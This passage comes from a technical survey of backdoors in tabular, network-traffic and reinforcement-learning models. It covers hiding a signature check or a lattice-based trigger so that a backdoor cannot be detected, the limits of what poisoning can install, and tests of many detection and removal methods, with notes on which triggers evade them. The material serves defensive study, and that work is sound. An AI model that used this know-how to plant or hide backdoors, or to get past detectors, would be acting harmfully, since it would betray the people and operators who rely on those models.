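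The input also needs enough room for the signature. Common signatures are 512 bits long, and the last two digits of a loan amount can hold fewer than seven bits. An application form with long text fields might have enough room, but a table of grades, terms and interest rates would not. A classifier that reads the sizes of 256 packets, like the one in *TrojanFlow*, could receive 512 bits if the sender added zero to three bytes to each packet, which encodes two bits per packet. But the sender would need to control all 256 sizes, including those of the server's replies. Flow records that contain only totals have much less room.

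A single decision tree cannot hide a signature check, because anyone can pick a leaf that the backdoor uses, follow the path to it from the top and write down an input that passes every test on the way, which would forge a signature. This argument does not extend to models that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, such as XGBoost, because finding an input that satisfies many trees at once can be very hard.

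### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that are undetectable with full access, but only for special kinds of network. In one of these, each unit in the single hidden layer multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds them up and takes a cosine. Training determines only how the units' outputs are combined. The attacker chooses the random weights so that adding a secret list of numbers to any input shifts every cosine by half a period. Since

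cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every unit's output changes sign, and so does the final decision.

Distinguishing these weights from ones honestly drawn at random is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could block this particular attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them.

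The trigger resembles CatBack's calculated change to a table row because the attacker adds the same list to every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and reuse the difference.

Later work has identified several limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. It therefore does not apply to ordinary trained networks, whose weights have no such known distribution, or to decision trees. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the secret list can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the cosine network's backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026)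 tries to build this backdoor and finds parts of it harder to implement than the theory suggests.

The lattice assumption has also become less certain. In December 2026, Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* described Anthropic's announcement of a new way to solve a lattice problem, which could in theory lead to breaking two forms of encryption. If the method extends to the lattice problems behind the cosine network, the proof of undetectability would no longer hold, but the signature backdoor could use a different kind of signature.

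Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deeper networks that hardly changes the distribution of the weights, so even a defender with unlimited computing power would gain little from examining them. The network's first layer must compress n inputs into m values using fixed random weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a defender's advantage over guessing is at most √(m/n). This bound is 0.1 for 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 values, but 0.7 for a flow record with 50 features compressed to 25 values, where it guarantees very little secrecy.

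Their backdoor also differs in that it lets the attacker turn any input into a distant one that receives almost the same output. An attacker could start with a benign flow record and obtain a very different record that the classifier also treats as benign. But the secret key determines how the two records differ, so the new one may not be a useful attack, or even possible traffic.

### What poisoning can install

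All these hidden backdoors require the attacker to control the model or its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve the same secrecy.

When poisoning succeeds, the victim's training algorithm has learned to recognise the trigger from examples with and without it. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly sorted by whether they contain the trigger, can run the same algorithm and get a model that recognises the trigger about equally well. If the trigger condition is too hard to learn, as a signature check should be, both the defender's attempt and the attacker's poisoning will fail.

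The result applies well to dirty-label attacks on tables. FT-Transformer learned one of Tabdoor's triggers from about 20 poisoned rows, so a defender should be able to train a detector for that trigger from about 20 triggered rows and enough clean ones. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples marked as triggered or not, and a bank that doesn't know it has a backdoor has none. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some of the malicious traffic or fraudulent applications and want to recognise the rest.

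The theorem also requires the training examples to follow the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested. It does not cover poisoned examples that an attacker has optimised using a secret key.

### When a defender can win

Since it may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an easier task. The defender checks one input at a time while the model is in use and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

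1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
2. Chance selects one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender knows the distribution only through random inputs labelled by the model under test, and needs no trusted labels. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 50 yes-or-no features has a VC dimension of 51. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that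 an attacker can limit this probability to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. Both bounds have a floor of one half, because the defender can always guess.

If the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender of the linear classifier wins at least 99.9% of the time, but if it affects one in 1,000, the formula guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For a neural network with a VC dimension of a million, the attacker can reduce the defender almost to guessing even at one input in a million.

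The defender wins by relearning the task from small samples. When ε is one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs labelled by the suspect model. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which f* differs from f. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's answer.

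The general version of this method can take far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Such scrambling is possible in theory but far too slow in practice, so the result suggests that very flexible models may be hard to defend, but it doesn't describe a likely attack.

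### Deep leaves in decision trees

Decision trees allow a much faster defence, at least when all features have yes-or-no values and every combination is equally likely. The defender follows the input's path through the tree and raises an alarm if the path tests too many different features.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1% error rate. The defender flags any input whose path tests at least 17 features. A random input has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep, so these leaves together catch fewer than 1% of clean inputs. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original or the backdoored tree. The trigger was chosen at random, so it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original tree.

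The guarantee requires ε to be below (0.01/1,000)², or one in ten billion. With yes-or-no features, a trigger that rare must specify at least 34 values. The "car repair" trigger specifies three and occurs in 0.8% of applications, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Real traffic also violates the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. A path may test for DNS, then port 53, then a small packet, and still end at a leaf that much of the traffic reaches. A defender could instead measure how much clean traffic reaches each leaf. Bachl and colleagues used a similar idea to prune their random forest, with mixed results.

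Checking each part of a computation for unusual values may fail in other models. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor that activates on only one input. When the overall input is random, every step of the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. The backdoor input therefore gives each step a common pattern, even though the input as a whole is extremely rare.

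The game's most important limitation for semantic triggers is that it picks x* at random. Without this rule, an attacker could choose an original model that already treats x* as an exception and a "backdoored" model that makes an exception of some other input. The defender would then receive identical evidence in both cases. But designers of semantic triggers choose the trigger, often after studying the data. The game is therefore a better model of a company that secretly agrees to approve one applicant who happens to walk in than of an attacker who searches a loan table for a suitable combination of values.

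### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. A trigger that covers a whole region of inputs can survive the noise. In *Stop-and-Go*, for example, small changes to the speeds and the gap could leave them inside the region where the car accelerates.

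*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that avoids querying the model near the suspicious input. Suppose the correct risk score for a loan is twice the applicant's debt level plus three times the number of missed payments. An applicant with a debt level of 4 and one missed payment should score 11, but a backdoor returns 0. The defender queries the model on two other applicants whose values average to the first applicant's, one with a debt level of 3 and two missed payments, the other with a debt level of 5 and none. They score 12 and 10, which average to 11. Neither applicant needs to resemble the trigger. By repeating this with other random pairs and combining the answers, the defender can recover a good score even if the model is occasionally wrong.

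The full method chooses the random inputs so that each one looks typical on its own. It works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For yes-or-no features, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have another method that produces an entire clean model. It works for a class of rules that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features. Their proofs require the suspect model to be accurate on average but assume nothing about its internal workings.

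This setting is closer to that of a semantic trigger, because the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution of ordinary data. Its conditions are still hard to meet for loans and traffic. Loan purposes such as "car repair" and "wedding" cannot be averaged, and the average of two flow records may not describe a possible connection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every distribution of inputs, so a defender has to know how ordinary loans or connections are distributed. The correct answers must also follow a simple rule. Even clean models misclassified many of the Lending Club loans, so it is unclear whether repayment follows a rule simple enough for these methods.

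## Tests of methods for detecting and removing backdoors

Each practical method for finding backdoors assumes that a backdoor leaves a particular kind of trace, whether in the training data, the model's internal activity, its weights, or the input changes that flip its predictions. Researchers developed most of these methods for images, and several depend on properties that tabular data and network traffic lack.

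### Unusual rows in the training data

Many older anomaly detectors first build a description of normal data and then look for whatever does not fit it. The detector that Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in *Isolation Forest* (2008) instead measures how easily each row can be separated from the others:

1. Take a small random sample of the rows.
2. Pick a random column and a random value between the column's smallest and largest values in the sample, and divide the rows at that value.
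3. Divide each part again in the same way until every row is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
4. Build many such trees and average the number of divisions needed to isolate each row. Rows that need few divisions are suspicious.

Suppose most loans in a table are between 5,000 and 40,000 and one is for 1,000,000. A random split between 5,000 and 1,000,000 isolates the large loan 96% of the time, so its path is very short whenever a tree splits on that column early. An out-of-bounds trigger gets a short path for the same reason.

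A row with the "car repair" trigger is not isolated quickly, because each division uses one column, and in every column thousands of other rows have the same value. The poisoned rows also resemble one another, which makes them harder to isolate. Sampling reduces this second problem a little, because a sample of 256 rows from a table with 1% poisoning contains only two or three poisoned rows. But if all their values are common, they still take about as long to isolate as any other row.

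### How many alarms are real

A detector that works well can still be hard to use when poisoned rows are rare. For example, in a table of 100,000 rows, a detector that flags 90% of poisoned rows and 5% of clean rows would flag nearly 5,000 clean rows.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned rows | Poisoned rows flagged | Clean rows flagged | Share of flagged rows that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
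| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

At the lower rate, an analyst would have to examine more than 50 flagged rows to find one poisoned row. For half the flagged rows to be poisoned, the detector would have to flag only about 0.09% of clean rows.

A defender could delete all the flagged rows without examining them. This would remove about 5% of the clean data, a tolerable loss for a large table, but the deleted rows are likely to describe the most unusual customers, so the model may get worse at judging such people. Enough poisoned rows may also remain to plant the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector misses 100 poisoned rows, and FT-Transformer learned one of Tabdoor's triggers from about 20.

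The problem gets worse when a detector checks inputs to a deployed model, because an attacker may use the trigger only a few times. If a monitor checks a million connections a day and ten carry the trigger, the same detector flags nine of them and about 50,000 clean connections.

### Activity inside the network

A neural network turns each input into a series of intermediate lists of numbers, one for each layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network trained on poisoned data should amplify the trigger in its later layers, because the trigger by itself is enough to predict the label. Their method uses this as follows:

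1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the numbers that one of the later layers produces for every training example, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these lists of numbers vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number the attacker could have poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

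Tran and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples stand out if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1% the distance is 24σ, and at 0.1% it is 77σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why light poisoning is harder to find.

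In image experiments, 250 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. The network trained after the clean-up misclassified marked images about as rarely as one trained only on clean data. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

This is a problem for tables and traffic, where many of the best classifiers are collections of decision trees with no hidden layers to examine. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that earlier attempts to run such methods directly on malware features were ineffective. A defender could train a neural network on the same data just for this test. CatBack's trigger carried over from TabNet to XGBoost, so the extra network would probably learn the backdoor too.

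Methods that examine a network's hidden layers can also miss poisoned data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that contain no visible trigger and resemble the target class inside the network. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images in a set that included 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests none of the flagged images was poisoned. A random selection of 135 would have included about 15 poisoned images. The poisoned images were therefore more typical of their class than many clean images, at least in the direction the method examines. In a table, triggers made of a class's most common values could have a similar effect.

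### When a clean class has several clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the similar idea that activity in a poisoned network's last hidden layer should differ between inputs that get the same label for different reasons. For example, the network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit", but it uses features of the speed-limit sign to label the first and features of the stop sign and the sticker to label the second.

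Their method groups the training examples by label, compresses each example's activity into a few numbers and divides each group into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not the data contain poison, so Chen and colleagues suggest three ways of deciding whether the smaller one is suspicious:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tended to divide into roughly equal halves, while poisoned examples formed a small cluster of their own.
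- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate. For their image and text data, they suggest treating scores above 0.10 to 0.15 as a warning.
- Train a new model without one of the clusters and let it label the missing examples. If it gives most of them a different label, the original labels were probably false.

Benign network traffic violates the assumption behind the size test. It includes web browsing, name lookups and nightly backups, so a clean class could easily split into clusters with 95% and 5% of the traffic. The suggested silhouette threshold does not work for this traffic either. In *Stop-and-Go*, the score was already 0.74 before the researchers added any trigger samples. The retraining test relies on false labels, so it misses correctly labelled poison unless the trigger itself makes benign examples look malicious.

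Accidental triggers can be hard to detect even in images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers found in models that nobody had attacked. Image sets with and without those triggers had overlapping scores, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A buyer who receives a finished model without its training data cannot use any of these methods. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for the trigger by experimenting with the model itself. They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern replaces each part of the input x:

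x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For each class, the method searches for the smallest mask that makes the model assign inputs from all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a backdoor targeting that class.

Several parts of this procedure have no obvious equivalent for tables and traffic. A partial mask makes sense for a pixel because blending two colors gives a color between them. But a mask of 0.5 on a port number would blend port 443 (encrypted web traffic) with port 53 (name lookups) to give port 248, which is unrelated to both. The procedure measures the size of an image trigger by the number of pixels it replaces. Counting columns is a poor substitute for tables, because changing one influential column may change a clean model's prediction. The comparison between classes also requires most classes to be free of backdoors,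 and a defender learns nothing from it when there are only two.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also point out, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, that existing searches assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the input. They therefore miss triggers that change each input differently, such as a change of style in an image. A search for fixed values could miss CatBack's calculated change and TrojanFlow's padding for the same reason.

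A trigger defined by a relation between readings is an intermediate case. A search that can overwrite three successive readings of the traffic-light queue could find the fixed sequence 12, 7, 14, which activates that backdoor. The defender would have proof that the model behaves strangely but would still have to work out the general rule behind the trigger.

### Deleting neurons and retraining

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the network, deletes the least active neurons until accuracy begins to drop, and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data. On one traffic-sign network, this lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%. An attacker who anticipated the pruning and moved the backdoor into neurons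 that clean inputs also use still succeeded 37% of the time.

A trigger made of ordinary values may have this second property without any effort by the attacker. The neurons that respond to a 36-month term or to car repairs are active for many honest applicants, so deleting them would affect the model's output for ordinary loans.

Fine-Pruning also needs examples that the defender knows are clean. Severi and colleagues argue that these are much harder to get in computer security than in image recognition, because experts have to analyse files and traffic to check that nobody has tampered with them. To see how much clean data such a method needs, they tested Selective Amnesia, which trains a network on random labels until it loses both its ability to do the task and the backdoor, then retrains it for the task on clean examples.

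One test applied the method to a neural network that detects the Neris botnet. With a clean set equal to 1% of the training data, the attack still worked. With 5%, its success rate fell from about 65% to 30%. Even 10% did not stop it completely, and verifying that much of a large traffic dataset by hand takes a great deal of work.

### A clean-up designed for security data

Severi and colleagues designed their own method for removing correctly labelled poisoned examples from data with only two classes. It needs no verified data and works with any type of classifier, because it cleans the training set before the final model is trained. The method relies on two facts about these attacks: the poisoned examples are all labelled "benign", and effective triggers tend to use influential features.

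1. Train a decision tree and keep only the features that matter most to it, 4 of 1,152 for network traffic and 16 of 2,351 for Windows programs.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters of similar values. One traffic dataset produced about 700 clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster, which usually contains at least half the data, is clean. Train a model on it together with all the malicious examples.
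4. Measure how badly this model predicts each remaining cluster. Add the best-predicted 5% of clusters to the training data, train again, and repeat until the model has received 80% of the clusters.
5. Discard the remaining clusters or "patch" them, which means overwriting their most important features with values drawn from the examples already accepted.

The error measure in the fourth step is the logarithmic loss. If the model gives a benign example a 90% chance of being benign, the loss is 0.1, and if it gives a 5% chance, the loss is 3.0. The traffic trigger consists of connections typical of a botnet, so a model that has not yet learned the backdoor classifies the poisoned examples as malicious. Their loss is therefore high, which leaves them at the end of the queue.

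The method worked very well for a gradient-boosting classifier and the trigger made of complete recorded connections. Before the clean-up, the attack succeeded 51% to 88% of the time across five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Afterwards, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, and never at three of the rates. The cleaned classifiers had F1 scores of 86% to 97%. Patching the suspicious clusters kept the score between 91% and 95%, but the attack then succeeded up to 11% of the time.

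The results for the neural network were much worse, although the paper's discussion of F1 scores omits them. With 80% of clusters included, the F1 score was 46% to 65%, and 11% to 32% of the poisoned examples remained. Clean classifiers in the team's earlier study missed 7% to 11% of the same botnet's traffic, so the clean-up probably caused most of the drop in F1 score. Small clusters contain rare but genuine behaviour as well as poison, and a network that never trains on that behaviour may classify it as an attack.

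### A trigger that resembles benign data

The clean-up was also weaker against the generated trigger, whose connections imitate ordinary traffic. Between 31% and 65% of these poisoned examples passed the 80% limit. This is expected because the method searches for benign examples that look malicious, and the model accepts a trigger earlier when it looks more ordinary.

(Severi and colleagues left the neural network out of this test, because the generated trigger often fooled it even without poisoning. Some of the success of that trigger is therefore evasion, and no amount of cleaning the training data would prevent it.)

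Another version of the method looked for clusters whose loss fell unusually sharply once the model had trained on them, as it should when the model learns a trigger. This preserved the classifier's normal performance, with F1 scores of about 97%, but gave much less protection. The generated trigger succeeded 30% to 62% of the time before the clean-up and 36% to 46% afterwards. At the lowest poisoning rate, the trigger succeeded slightly more often after the clean-up than before.

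The same version worked much better for Windows programs. Severi and colleagues trained LightGBM on a tenth of the EMBER data and used their two strongest methods of choosing trigger values, which pick each value separately. Discarding suspicious clusters reduced these attacks' success rates from 25–99% to 6–7%. It reduced the success rate of the combined strategy, whose triggers match real benign files, from 4–49% to less than 2%. This last result is the best so far against an in-distribution trigger in such data, though each figure averages only a few runs.

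Patching failed on the same programs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it raised the combined trigger's success from 4% to 20%. The researchers do not explain the increase, but patching gives a benign label to rows with an artificial mixture of values, which may train the classifier to classify unusual combinations as benign.

The cleaned malware classifiers also flagged about 2% of harmless files, compared with about 1.7% after patching. At the 2% rate, a product that scans a million harmless files would raise about 20,000 false alarms, and Severi and colleagues stress how expensive false alarms are for security companies. They also expect attackers to adapt, for example by mixing influential and unimportant features so that the poisoned examples no longer form a cluster, but they did not test this.

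### Clustering the reasons for a prediction

Høyheim and colleagues cluster the reasons for each prediction instead of the data. Their method relies on the neural network's ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For any given input, some units are switched off, and the rest of the network computes a weighted sum of the features. The connections still in use are called active paths.

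A tiny network shows how this works. It has two features, x and y, and two hidden units:

- A = max(0, 2x − y)
- B = max(0, y − 5)
- output = 3A + 4B

The network weights x and y differently in the following two predictions. When x = 4 and y = 3, only A is active, and the output is 3 × 5 = 15. Feature x contributes 6 × 4 = 24 and y contributes −3 × 3 = −9. When x = 1 and y = 6, only B is active, and the output is 4. Feature y contributes 4 × 6 = 24, x contributes nothing, and a constant subtracts 20.

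Høyheim and colleagues calculate these contributions for every flow that the model classifies as benign, cluster flows with similar contributions, and compare each cluster with the largest one. If a feature contributes far more in a small cluster, an analyst examines its values there. To remove a backdoor without retraining, they find the active paths that triggered flows often use and set the weights between the suspicious features and the first hidden layer to zero on those paths.

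The method was tested on a classifier with 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights, trained on flow records from simulated attacks on a small company. The trigger was put into 1% of the records, and the malicious ones were relabeled "benign". In one experiment, the trigger set the highest time-to-live value in the flow to 66. In another, it also set the lowest value to 61.

| | Trigger in one feature | Trigger in two features |
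|---|---|---|
| Triggered flows in the suspicious cluster | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
| Triggered attacks detected before the weights were cut | 5% | 0% |
| Triggered attacks detected afterwards | 91% | 90% |
| Attacks without the trigger detected before and afterwards | 91% and 91% | 91% and 91% |

The backdoor almost disappeared, and performance on clean traffic hardly changed. But simply counting the values in each column would have exposed both triggers, because the clean flows had values between 62 and 64, and the trigger values of 66 and 61 fell outside that range. With the two-feature trigger, 12% of the triggered flows ended up in the main cluster, compared with 0.1% with the one-feature trigger. The trigger features' contributions also differed less between the clusters. The researchers say this smaller difference suggests that the method may be less robust against triggers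 with several features, but they caution that it could be specific to this dataset.

The cut also did little harm to the classifier because the time-to-live is normally a weak indicator of whether traffic is malicious. A semantic trigger might combine a common duration, packet count and port. The classifier needs those features to identify malicious traffic, and clean flows would often use the same paths as triggered ones.

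The method needs data in which enough examples carry the trigger. A company that trained on a poisoned dataset has such data, but someone who downloads a model usually does not. An expert must also review the clusters, because strong overfitting or an ordinary correlation can produce the same kind of cluster as a backdoor. An analyst will be suspicious of a classifier that labels any flow with a time-to-live of 66 as benign, but few would object if it did the same for short connections to port 53, since most of those are harmless DNS lookups.

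### Monitoring an agent's neurons

Methods that clean a dataset are little help to someone who buys a trained controller. Vyas and colleagues assume the buyer has only the controller and an unmodified environment, and wants an alarm while the controller is running.

Vyas and colleagues used the grid world in which Ashcraft and Karra had taught an agent to walk into lava when the lava forms a cross. They trained a backdoored agent and a clean one, both of which reached the goal in about 95% of episodes without the trigger. They then recorded the backdoored agent's neuron activity when the goal was visible and when the trigger was visible, and found clear differences between the two in many neurons.

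Their detector needs only clean episodes. For each neuron, it stores a normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the neuron's activity. It raises an alarm if too many neurons are outside their ranges at once. With 256 neurons, about ten are outside on average even when nothing is wrong. The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others.

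This is the most encouraging result for in-distribution triggers, because the detector had no examples of the trigger and every object in the scene was familiar. The defence that cleans the agent's observations failed against the Breakout trigger and took several days to run, whereas counting active neurons takes almost no computation. A car could hand control to a person when the detector raises an alarm.

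However, the 92% is probably somewhat optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of percentiles with 80 alarm limits each and reported the combination that performed best on triggered episodes. A real buyer could not measure that performance. The test also contained about as many triggered episodes as clean ones. If an attacker used the trigger in one episode out of 1,000, only 3% of the alarms would come from triggered episodes.

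It is also unclear whether the detector responds to the backdoor or to an unusual arrangement of lava. The researchers had a clean agent but do not report its neuron activity when a lava cross was visible. If its neurons reacted just as strongly, the method would be an anomaly detector based on neuron activity. That could still be useful, but it would probably miss triggers that sometimes appear in clean episodes, such as the congestion trigger in *Stop-and-Go*. The agent also received a grid of objects as input, and nobody has shown that a controller with three or four readings produces equally distinctive activity.

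### Comparing a model with trusted copies

Berta and colleagues propose a test for customers who outsource training to a company but keep control of the data. The customer trains a few clean models and a few with known backdoors, using the procedure the company is supposed to follow. The customer measures how much each model's outputs differ from those of the clean models, sets the threshold that best separates the two groups, and checks which side the company's model falls on.

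The tests used image models whose backdoor was an extra kind of picture in one class. The score was the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. With 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, the best versions of the method scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on the two main datasets. K-Arm, a newer method related to Neural Cleanse, scored at most 0.36, probably because there was no small trigger to reconstruct.

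This approach may suit banks and network operators better than it suits users of large image models, because a tabular classifier takes little time to train. But it requires a clean dataset. If an attacker has poisoned the data itself, the customer's supposedly clean models will also contain the backdoor, and the comparison will not reveal it.

### Removing a trigger without removing the backdoor

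Suppose the bank discovers the "car repair" trigger. It adds applications with the three values to the training data, labels them correctly and retrains the model until the trigger no longer works. But the model may have learned a broader rule from the poisoned rows, such as a term of about three years, any vehicle expense and three to five years in a job. The attacker could then still activate the backdoor by applying for a motorcycle loan that fits this rule.

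Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied this problem in image models. They averaged a network's internal activity on clean images, did the same for those images with the trigger added, and used the difference between the averages as the direction in which the trigger shifts the activity. They then changed each clean image in many small steps to raise the target class's score and shift the activity in that direction. They call the results alternative triggers.

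Next, they applied two defences, BAN and NAD, to backdoored networks that sort images into ten classes. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. Four kinds of original trigger then succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time after BAN and 63% to 85% after NAD.

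Similarly, retraining on correctly labelled images with the original trigger usually stopped that trigger from working, but alternative triggers often remained effective. When the researchers retrained on the alternative triggers instead, they could easily find new ones for most of the backdoors. A success rate measured only with the original trigger can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

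It is less certain how much of this comes from the backdoor. Attackers can often fool image networks that have no backdoor by calculating a small change for each picture. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do not work on clean networks, but do not report how often their calculated changes do. They argue that an alternative trigger uses the backdoor because it pushes the network in the same internal direction as the original trigger. But that direction raises the score of the target class, so any change that leads to the target class might push the network partly the same way.

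The experiment also did not measure how common alternative triggers are in tables or traffic. An attacker can easily change every pixel of an image slightly, but a loan applicant cannot adjust every column and a malware operator cannot freely choose every packet. Defenders still need to test more than the exact trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, for example, the controller also accelerated in states some distance from the trigger's centre. After removing the "car repair" trigger, the bank should try neighbouring terms, purposes and employment periods, and compare the approvals with those of a model trained without the suspicious rows.

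Høyheim and colleagues cut weights to disconnect a feature from the backdoor's paths instead of correcting one value. This might also stop neighbouring values such as 65 or 67 from triggering the backdoor, but they tested only the values they had planted.

### Which methods worked on which triggers

The table combines these results with those that researchers published alongside their attacks. The figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Two percentages joined by "to" are the attack success rates before and after the defence.

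| Method | Trigger | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | malware features, values chosen separately | Severi and colleagues, 2020 | found all 6,000 poisoned files, with many false alarms |
| Isolation Forest | malware features, values that occur together in real files | Severi and colleagues, 2020 | found about 200 of 6,000 |
| Isolation Forest | calculated change to table rows | Tajalli and colleagues | found none of 520 on the census table |
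| Isolation Forest | added network connections | Severi and colleagues, 2023 | better than chance, but mostly false alarms |
| Spectral Signatures | out-of-bounds values in tables | Pleiter and colleagues | separated most poisoned rows |
| Spectral Signatures | common values in tables | Pleiter and colleagues | weaker separation, with overlap on HIGGS |
| Spectral Signatures | calculated change to table rows | Tajalli and colleagues | failed in more than 75% of cases |
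| Activation clustering | region of speeds and distances | Wang and colleagues, *Stop-and-Go* | no visible separation |
| Neural Cleanse | calculated change to table rows | Tajalli and colleagues | missed it on the only table with more than two classes |
| Neural Cleanse | trigger for one malware family | Yang and colleagues | missed it |
| Pruning of tree branches | varying time-to-live | Bachl and colleagues | nearly removed on one dataset, 30% success left on the other |
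| Active paths | out-of-bounds time-to-live | Høyheim and colleagues | found and almost completely removed |
| Clean-up by clusters, 80% limit | recorded botnet connections, gradient boosting | Severi and colleagues, 2024 | 51–88% to 0–6% |
| Clean-up by clusters, change in loss | generated connections, gradient boosting | Severi and colleagues, 2024 | 30–62% to 36–46% |
| Clean-up by clusters, change in loss | malware features, values that occur together in real files | Severi and colleagues, 2024 | 4–49% to 1–2% |
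| Cleaning of observations | missing tile in Breakout | Vyas and colleagues | failed |
| Normal ranges for neurons | cross of lava in a grid world | Vyas and colleagues | caught 92% of triggered episodes, with 3% false alarms |

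## Evidence from real datasets and deployed systems

Researchers planted almost all the triggers in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, a model can also learn an accidental trigger from flawed data. Companies rarely disclose attacks on their models, so much more is known about the flawed data.

### What published traffic classifiers had learned

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, examined traffic classifiers that other researchers had published with excellent scores. Their tool, Trustee, imitates a classifier with a decision tree small enough for a person to read:

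1. Let the classifier label its own training data.
2. Train a decision tree on a random part of the data, for example 30%, using the classifier's answers as labels.
3. Find examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree, add them to the data again with the classifier's answers, and train a new tree. Repeat this about 50 times and keep the tree that agrees with the classifier most often.
4. Cut off all but the few branches that handle the most examples.
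5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times and choose the tree that agrees best with the others.

One of the classifiers distinguishes traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. It receives 784 bytes from each session, yet a decision tree that tests only three of those bytes reproduced all its decisions.

Jacobs and colleagues traced the three bytes to a difference in file format. The recordings of ordinary traffic include Ethernet headers, which contain the hardware addresses of network cards. About 90% of the VPN recordings lack these headers, which shifts all the later bytes. Byte 49 is a protocol number (6 or 17) in most VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in the other sessions. The tree's main test, whether byte 49 is at most 17, therefore detects the file format rather than VPN use.

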